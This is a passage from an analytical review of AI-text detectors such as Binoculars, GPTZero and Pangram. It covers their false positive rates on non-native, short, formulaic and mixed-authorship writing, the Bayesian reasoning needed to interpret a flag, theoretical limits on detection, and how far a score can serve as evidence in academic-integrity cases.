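Later studies disagree. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) reports that Binoculars was only 68.34 per cent accurate on essays by German and Spanish speakers, and Fast-DetectGPT 71.7 per cent. Beginners' essays were the hardest to classify. The errors behind these figures may include missed machine texts as well as human texts wrongly flagged, so the figures don't give a false positive rate.

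*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used 5,138 essays by Asian learners and a small group of native speakers, and had 12 language models imitate each essay's writer. Binoculars was about 94 to 95 per cent accurate for the learners at every level of proficiency and 90 per cent accurate for the native speakers. The higher accuracy for learners is very little evidence that they were falsely accused less often, because twelve in every thirteen texts came from a machine. A detector that caught every machine text and falsely accused every human writer would still have been 92 per cent accurate.

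#### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different groups of writers. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from an editing company, where Jeong works, and ran 13 detectors on each one before and after a native speaker had edited it. These are some of the false positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022:

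| Detector | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Average entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates are not very informative. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 throughout. For average log-probability, that cut-off corresponds to a mean surprisal of 5 nats, or a perplexity of 148, and ordinary English prose nearly always scores lower. Fast-DetectGPT's rate of 25 per cent may also have little to do with non-native English. In RAID benchmark figures that Li and Wan reproduce, it flagged 23.2 per cent of human texts in general at a cut-off of 0.5, though the two projects may have converted its scores differently.

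The near-zero rate for Binoculars is the figure most likely to mislead. A low Binoculars score indicates a machine, but the conversion that Park and colleagues print gives a higher AI rating to a *higher* score. If they ran it as printed, the near-zero rate means only that almost no document scored above 1. Their average rating of 0.384 would then correspond to a Binoculars score of about 0.905, almost exactly Hans and colleagues' threshold, and about half of these human documents might be classified as machine-written. If they inverted the ratio first, the average score would be about 1.10, which is well within the human range. The paper doesn't make clear which they did.

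The changes after editing are better evidence, because both versions of a document went through the same conversion. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose when a native speaker improved the English. The entropy detector also rated the edited text as more machine-like, and the shift was larger when the editor had revised more heavily. The classifier MAGE shifted towards judging the text human.

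This appears to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that TOEFL essays looked less machine-like after ChatGPT enriched their English. The likely reason is that non-native writing affects perplexity in two opposite ways. A small vocabulary makes a text easier to predict, while mistakes and unidiomatic phrases make it harder. ChatGPT added rarer words, which raised perplexity, whereas the editors corrected grammar and smoothed the phrasing, which probably lowered it. If so, learners whose English is correct but plain are most at risk of having their work mistaken for a machine's.

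Detectors from early 2023 wrongly flagged many non-native writers' work as AI-generated, largely because it had low perplexity. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than the one people usually quote. It is still unclear how far it applies to Binoculars, since one result is very good, one is poor and one depends on the direction of a formula.

### Formulaic and technical writing

Formulaic genres also lead to false accusations because their text has low perplexity. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites one study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, and another, on medical informatics, in which the false-positive rate exceeded 8 per cent for some types of journal.

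Much higher figures exist, but they don't all concern perplexity. Creanga and Dinu found that a trained classifier flagged 76.3 per cent of human-written scientific abstracts. Raising its threshold to 0.9999 got rid of the false positives, but the classifier then caught only 1.2 per cent of machine texts. Yet plain perplexity did better on these abstracts than on any of the other four kinds of writing they tested:

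| Kind of writing | AUROC of the perplexity score |
|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.755 |
| Peer reviews | 0.730 |
| Reddit posts | 0.606 |
| WikiHow instructions | 0.559 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.497 |

So perplexity can still rank human and machine texts in a formal genre. But each AUROC compares texts of the same genre, and applying one threshold to every genre creates another problem. A threshold chosen on Reddit posts may be far too high for abstracts, where human writing is already predictable. Setting the threshold on human texts of the same genre solves this, if enough of them exist.

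The instructions for a piece of writing affect these signals, as its genre does. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) had models from four families carry out 45 writing tasks in Russian, with each task worded in several ways. Each comparison was between two texts by the same model. Rewording the task made the texts less machine-like on three measures, including one that used a language model's probabilities, and more machine-like on a fourth, in which another model acted as judge. Kirichenko argues that rigid briefs, house rules and templates make human writing more like what people associate with machines. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because models wrote all the paired texts, but it does show that a score can change even when the author stays the same.

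### Languages the scoring model knows poorly

Detectors usually err on unfamiliar languages by mistaking machine text for human text. Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on texts in Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian and Arabic, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. False positives remained rare, but the detector classed much of the machine text as human in all four languages. Binoculars also did poorly on La Cava and Tagarelli's multilingual news articles, which fits this pattern.

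The Falcon models that Binoculars uses had seen little text in such languages, so they predict it poorly and assign low probabilities even to fluent, conventional sentences. Hans and colleagues also generated sequences of random tokens, which Binoculars scored at about 1.35 on average, further from the machine range than typical human prose. A high score therefore means that the scoring models would be unlikely to generate the text, which is true of good human writing, gibberish and competent Urdu.

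Hans and colleagues expect a stronger pair of multilingual models to catch more of ChatGPT's text in these languages. That seems plausible, but changing the models would also mean setting a new threshold and rechecking the false positive rate in every language.

### Short texts and mixed authorship

Short texts cause both kinds of error, because a few unusual or very predictable tokens can determine the average. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, recommends a minimum of 300 words. According to *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), the company has said its detector shows a significant gap between native and non-native writers only below that length.

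Chambers and Kelley tested 59,947 Reddit posts, each at least 1,000 characters long, with a classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2's output. It flagged posts more often when they were shorter or had lower perplexity. It also flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from forums for autistic people, compared with 1.5 per cent of posts from general forums. The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, but length doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers cut every post to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. Perplexity doesn't explain it either, because it was slightly higher in the posts from the autism forums.

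Documents written partly by a person and partly by a machine are harder to classify, because one score covers both parts. In a toy text, the model wrote half the tokens at a temperature of 0.5 and a person wrote the other half. The model's half averages 1.36 bits per token and the person's half averages 2.25, so the whole text averages about 1.81. With one model as both observer and performer, the Binoculars score is 0.78 for the model's half, 1.29 for the person's half and 1.03 for the whole text. A threshold of 0.901 would therefore miss the model's contribution. If the model had written four fifths of the text, the score would be 0.88, and the same threshold would flag the whole document, including the fifth that the person wrote.

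Scoring each part separately would avoid the averaging, but the parts are often too short. Kirichenko describes a study of 1,445 texts that people wrote with a model's help, in which nearly half had an average of three sentences or fewer before the author changed. The best method for dividing these texts and labelling the parts scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study Kirichenko cites, people and models had mixed their work word by word, and detectors based on token probabilities averaged an F1 score of only 0.46.

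Machine translation is a case of shared authorship, since a person supplies the content and a machine the wording. On CoAT, a large Russian collection, detection was 62.1 per cent accurate for machine translations and 99 per cent accurate for text that models had written freely. A missed translation may not be an error, depending on whether the reader cares about who had the ideas or who chose the words.

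### Sampling settings and unfamiliar models

Detectors depend on generators favouring likely tokens, so text from a generator with unusual settings can go undetected. At a very high temperature, the toy model picks all four tokens equally often, as the human does, and no detector could tell the two apart. Real models can even produce text that is less predictable than human writing. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling from GPT-2 produced text with almost twice the perplexity of human writing. A detector that flags text below a perplexity threshold would have had to flag the human texts too in order to catch those samples.

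RAID, a benchmark that Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, made this weakness widely known. It contains over six million machine texts generated with several sampling settings. According to Kirichenko's summary, its main finding was that detectors' performance collapsed when the sampling method changed. RAID also includes texts altered on purpose, and deliberate rewriting generally weakens the signals that detectors use.

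RAID's results also show that the share of human texts a detector wrongly flags means little without the cut-off. In the figures that Li and Wan reproduce, a detector built on GLTR's word ranks flagged 99.3 per cent of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.05 per cent at 0.95. Binoculars flagged none at either cut-off.

The model that wrote the text matters just as much. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tests Binoculars on student-style essays by five models. Its results, out of 100, were:

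| Model that wrote the essays | Result for Binoculars |
|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 99.6 |
| ChatGPT | 97.5 |
| GPT4All | 94.9 |
| Dolly | 73.9 |
| Claude | 44.6 |

Binoculars scored below 9 for every model, including ChatGPT, on answers to the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. A detector can therefore work almost perfectly on one model's essays and fail on the same model's answers to questions. Kirichenko also cites a test of seven detectors in which the share of machine texts caught fell as low as zero on unfamiliar subjects and generators, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

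One reason for misses is divergence. If the scoring model's probabilities differ greatly from the writer's, the writer's most natural choices look surprising.

Most of these generators date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures don't give the error rates for the models people use at the end of 2026. It is hard to guess whether those rates are higher or lower. Heavier post-training would make new models' text more predictable and so easier to detect, but the new models may also differ more from the small open models that do the scoring, which would make detection harder.

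### Did Binoculars fail in October 2026?

In their October 2026 paper, Creanga and Dinu report that Binoculars reached only 50.3 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.217 on texts of which half were by people. Guessing would give about the same accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.5. The lower AUROC means that the detector ranked a random human text as more machine-like than a random machine text 78 per cent of the time, so its scores did separate human from machine text, but in the wrong direction.

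This result could come from a simple mistake. Software that calculates AUROC normally expects machine texts to have the higher scores, but Binoculars gives the higher scores to human texts. Thorat and Caines (2025) point out in *DACTYL*, which introduces another collection of test texts, that one must multiply Binoculars scores by −1 before calculating the AUROC. If Creanga and Dinu left out this step, the correct value is 1 − 0.217, or 0.783.

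The accuracy fits this explanation. When a score points the wrong way, almost any threshold in the middle of the range gives an accuracy well below 50 per cent. The best threshold is so extreme that it puts nearly every text in the same class, which gives about 50 per cent on a balanced set. A threshold unsuited to the scoring models could also put nearly every text in one class, even when the score points the right way.

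The reversal may also be real. Most of the machine texts came from Bloomz, and some property of that model could make its text's perplexity high relative to the cross-entropy that Binoculars divides by. That would be odd, because in the same paper machine text had lower GPT-2 perplexity than human text, and perplexity ranked the two kinds correctly more often than not in four of the five genres. Dividing by cross-entropy would have had to turn a weak but useful signal into a strong but misleading one. The paper doesn't report the scoring models, the threshold or the direction of the score, so ruling this out would require rerunning the test.

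A reversed sign is the more likely explanation. The AUROC would then be 0.783, slightly above the best result for plain perplexity in the same paper and far below the nearly perfect results that Hans and colleagues reported for ChatGPT. This would suggest that Binoculars still works on this collection, but only moderately well.

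## How much can a score prove about one document?

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely it is that a machine wrote it. That depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of all the essays that were machine-written. The false positive rate alone is not enough, because it is the share of human essays that the detector flags, and the teacher needs the share of flagged essays that people wrote.

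### From error rates to probabilities

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, through a detector with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The detector flags 900 of the machine-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 91 per cent of its flags are right. If the false positive rate were 5 per cent, it would flag 450 human essays, and only 67 per cent of its flags would be right.

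If machines wrote only 1 per cent of the essays, even the lower false positive rate would produce 99 false flags against 90 correct ones. A flagged essay would then be slightly more likely to have been written by a human than by a machine, even though the detector classified 98.9 per cent of all the essays correctly.

| Share of essays written by machines | Flags that are right, at 1% false positives | Flags that are right, at 5% false positives |
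|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If 10 per cent of essays are machine-written, the odds that a given essay is machine-written are 1 to 9 before the detector flags it. A flag multiplies those odds by 90, raising them to 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 per cent.

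The odds that a document is AI-written, before any test is run, can change quickly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. It flagged almost nothing in the three admissions cycles up to 2022, but in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56 per cent of applicants. A flag that would almost certainly have been a mistake on a 2021 essay is probably right on a 2025 one.

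The older essays also provide a false positive rate for exactly this kind of writing, which makes it possible to estimate the machine-written share of a whole group:

machine share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the first example above, the detector flags 9.9 per cent of the essays, and (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1) gives the correct 10 per cent. The estimate for the group can therefore be accurate even when nobody can tell which flags are wrong.

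Small error rates also add up over many checks. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 1 per cent, a student who hands in 40 honest essays has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag. According to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Turnitin reports a false positive rate below 1 per cent for documents and below 4 per cent for single sentences. At 4 per cent per sentence, a human essay of 30 sentences would have a 71 per cent chance of at least one false flag, again if errors are independent.

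A detector's errors are probably not independent, because a writer whose style misleads it once is likely to mislead it again. Different detectors also tend to make errors on the same documents, so checking with a second one adds less than one might expect. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested unanimously flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have unanimously flagged about 3 at most.

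### Where the threshold comes from

To get a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a developer scores a large set of human texts and sets the threshold so that only 1 per cent of them are classified as machine-written. The rate should hold for new texts of the same kind, but may not for texts of a different length, subject or language.

Length alone can change it a great deal. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive what happens to a threshold set on texts of n₀ tokens when someone applies it to texts of n tokens. If human texts have the same average score at every length, the new false positive rate is:

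1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, and z is the number of standard deviations that gives the original rate (2.33 for 1 per cent). Scores of shorter texts vary more, so more human texts cross the line. If 1 per cent of human texts cross it at the original length, 5 per cent cross it at half that length and 12.2 per cent at a quarter.

Janga and Zhan then tested this on real texts from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews. A Binoculars threshold set to give 5 per cent false positives at 200 tokens gave 29.4 per cent at 10 tokens. With plain log-likelihood, the same procedure gave only 1 per cent at 10 tokens, because short human texts are harder to predict on average and so look more human. But plain log-likelihood is of no use at that length. Even with a threshold set for 10 tokens, it caught 3.7 per cent of the machine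 texts and flagged 4.8 per cent of the human ones.

Binoculars gave human texts an average score of 0.899 at every length. Hans and colleagues' published threshold of 0.901 would have flagged roughly half of these texts, assuming both projects calculate the score the same way. The share of human texts flagged also depends on their subject. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold for all three collections flagged 13.2 per cent of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8 per cent of human news passages.

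Setting a separate threshold for each length fixes the length problem. Janga and Zhan compare a new text with m human texts of similar length and calculate:

p = (1 + number of human texts that look at least as machine-like) / (m + 1)

If 4 of 999 human texts look at least as machine-like as the new one, p is 0.005. Flagging every text with p of 0.05 or less kept the average false positive rate at 5 per cent at all lengths, though not within each collection. The chance that a person wrote the text also depends on the starting odds, so a p of 0.005 doesn't mean that chance is 0.5 per cent.

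A weak score is still weak evidence when its threshold is set correctly. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 59.1 per cent of machine texts and flagged 6.8 per cent of human ones in the main test. If machines had written 10 per cent of the texts, only about half of the flagged texts would have been machine-written. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should return "insufficient evidence at this length" when it would catch too few machine texts. If the minimum catch rate were 80 per cent, every detector they tried would have returned this at every length they tried.

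In some cases no threshold works. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tests widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh text, and one flagged 79.6 per cent of human essays. When their thresholds were reset to give 1 per cent false positives, none of these detectors caught more than 1.3 per cent of machine passages. Zero-shot detectors kept their false positive rates between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent on new human texts but missed much of the machine text.

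#### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is a detector's true positive rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. Most schools would consider only false positive rates below 1 per cent, which make up a hundredth of that average. A detector could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a fairly small open language model, to classify texts from one benchmark and tested it on academic texts from another. Its AUROC was high, at 0.920, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent it caught only 4.2 per cent of the machine texts. Among 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, those rates would produce 42 correct flags and 90 false ones.

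The probability a classifier reports can be just as misleading. Shen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of ten kinds. It gave 60.4 per cent of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. It still ranked machine texts above human ones fairly well. With a new threshold for each kind of writing, set to give 1 per cent false positives, it caught an average of 58.8 per cent of machine texts. Someone without human texts of the right kind couldn't have set those thresholds, and would have seen only a high probability that a human text was machine-written.

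### Is there a limit for every detector?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that even the best possible detectors may become unreliable. Their result uses the total variation (TV) distance between human and machine text, which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text is in the set and the probability that a machine text is. TV ranges from 0, if the two sources have identical distributions, to 1, if they never produce the same text.

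The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The true positive rate is the machine's probability of producing a text in the set, and the false positive rate is the human's. The true positive rate therefore can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90 per cent of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a TV of at least 0.89.

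The theorem holds for any two sources, so the dispute is about how large TV is and how it changes as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks. Their evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial three-token texts and from GPT-2. Larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human web text, but by a crude measure that sorted all tokens into five groups. These models were trained only to imitate text, whereas in Sui's measurements post-training usually widened the gap with human writing. A more capable model does not necessarily write more like a person, although developers could train one to.

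Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but reply that TV grows with the amount of text. This growth can be fast. In the toy language, TV between the model and a human who uses all four tokens equally often is 0.25 for one token, 0.65 for ten and above 0.99 for a hundred. The ten-token figure is the difference between the 78 per cent of machine texts and the 13 per cent of human texts that the best threshold flagged.

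Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance for one sample. If TV falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the detector needs four times as many samples. Their basic result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. An extended version allows sentences on the same topic to depend on each other, but requires more of them. These results are useful to an investigator who has hundreds of posts from one social media account.

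In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, averaging two of them would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so some of the gain probably came from the way the classifier learned from pairs.

These results settle very little about a single 300-word essay. The limit from Sadasivan and colleagues is useful only if one knows the total variation distance between human and model essays of that length on that subject, and even a high limit doesn't mean that any existing detector reaches it. The reply from Chakraborty and colleagues requires more text from the same source. A student's other essays may not qualify, because the student could have used a model only for this one.

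Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, adds that both arguments treat human writing as one known distribution. A university has thousands of different writers and usually doesn't know how any of them writes. Suppose 10 per cent of students write so much like a machine that the TV between each student's writing and machine text is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80 per cent of machine texts must flag at least 75 per cent of these students' honest essays, which is at least 7.5 per cent of all honest essays. If no student may face a false positive rate above 1 per cent, the detector can catch at most 6 per cent of machine texts.

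The arithmetic is right, but Garland picked the numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Garland argues that many students may write this way, citing how many TOEFL essays were flagged by the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. But a detector from early 2023 could wrongly flag an essay that is still distinguishable from machine text. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others.

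### Trained classifiers and human readers

Trained classifiers can learn any regular difference between human and machine writing, including favourite words and paragraph structure, so they don't necessarily share perplexity's weaknesses.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four models. At a score threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent and GPTZero 0.7 per cent. Pangram missed 1 to 3 per cent of the machine passages, depending on which model wrote them.

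They also tested an open classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output. Even with a threshold chosen for each genre to fit these same texts, it flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of human passages as machine-written. Training a classifier evidently doesn't guarantee that it works well, particularly when the training examples come from a model several generations old.

Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions choose the highest false positive rate they can accept, then adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. Pangram could meet a limit of 0.5 per cent and still catch nearly all machine text. They also report results for a limit of 0.01 per cent, but their test, like the one of Binoculars, is too small to confirm a rate that low.

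Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a newer test with the detector versions available in June 2026. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 well-known writers, and the machine texts came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a simple prompt and others after being given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, imitated style |
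|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 3.8% | 0.3% | 18% |

Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, if machines wrote 1 per cent of the texts and the detector caught 90 per cent of those, about 60 per cent of the texts it flagged would be machine-written. The result also implies that hardly any of these authors write as much like a simply prompted machine as Garland's hypothetical students do. But they are established writers, and students may be different.

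Originality.ai flagged 10 per cent of the human fiction, whereas Jabarian and Imas had found a rate of 0.3 per cent on extracts from novels. The two tests used different versions, thresholds and books, but a buyer who relied on the earlier figure would have greatly underestimated how often the detector flagged human fiction in the later test. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24 to 29 per cent of the imitations.

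Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but those two measures alone don't account for its results. According to Isley and colleagues, GPTZero estimates separate probabilities that a document is human-written, AI-written or mixed, which takes more than a perplexity cut-off.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) compared software with human readers on 300 non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. In the first round, four readers with little experience of writing with language models caught 57 per cent of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at an average of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

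Five people who often wrote or edited with such models did far better. Russell and colleagues found that the five people's majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. The table shows the percentage of machine articles caught, with 30 articles in each column. "Humanised" articles are ones that the model wrote under instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing.

| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
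|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Pangram | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPTZero | 100 | 100 | 76.7 | 46.7 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100 | 56.7 | 86.7 | 23.3 |
| Binoculars | 100 | 60.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 |

On plain GPT-4o articles, the zero-shot detectors did as well as anything else. They fell behind when the text was paraphrased or humanised, presumably because rewriting changes token probabilities more than it changes the signs the experts looked for, which included overused words such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

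A single expert is much less reliable than the majority. One of the five wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the human articles, and another caught only 59 per cent of the machine ones. After one reader had a near-perfect first round, Russell and colleagues recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds.

Most teachers probably fall between the two groups. Five admissions officers who judged essays for Isley and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.70. The answer key consisted of GPTZero's verdicts, so the figure measures how well the officers agreed with the software.

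### Scores as evidence

OpenAI released a trained classifier for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing "its low rate of accuracy" (*New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, 2023). The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that in OpenAI's own tests the classifier caught 26 per cent of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. At those rates, a flag multiplied the odds that a text was machine-written by only 2.9. If 1,000 of 10,000 essays were machine-written, the classifier would have correctly flagged 260 essays and wrongly flagged 810.

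The withdrawal was reasonable, but it is weak evidence about the detectors on sale in 2026. Some university guidance is weak evidence too. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* states that, as of mid-2024, no service could identify AI text better than chance. That claim was too strong even then, because the page cites a study of medical papers in which detectors performed poorly but better than chance, catching about 63 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagging about 25 per cent of human text.

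The university's practical advice doesn't depend on that claim. Its teaching staff know of no detector accurate enough to provide evidence in an academic integrity case, and they advise against uploading students' work without consent. They suggest having students write in a shared folder that records every version, or discussing the finished work with them.

Garland likewise argues that a score should not be the only evidence in a misconduct case, and proposes that universities measure false positive rates separately for different groups of students and types of assignment. They could do this with essays written before ChatGPT, provided the assignments haven't changed much.

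A score calls for caution partly because nobody can check it against a source. Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* points out that a plagiarism checker can produce the source a student copied, whereas an AI detector has none to show. An accused student therefore has no comparison to examine for errors.

Evidence that doesn't depend on an essay's wording can make up for the weakness of a detector's score. Suppose machines wrote 1 per cent of the essays, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the human ones. The odds that a machine wrote a flagged essay are then 10 to 11. If the version history shows that the whole text appeared in one paste, and this is ten times as common with machine essays as with human ones (an invented figure), the odds rise to about 9 to 1. A series of drafts written over two weeks would lower them.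 Running the essay through a similar detector would hardly change them.

Refusing to use detectors doesn't prevent unfair suspicion. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI but didn't screen essays with software. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for the rest of the application. Admissions officers also gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after adjustment for quality and GPTZero's classification. Any applicants they wrongly suspected would have had no detector result to dispute.
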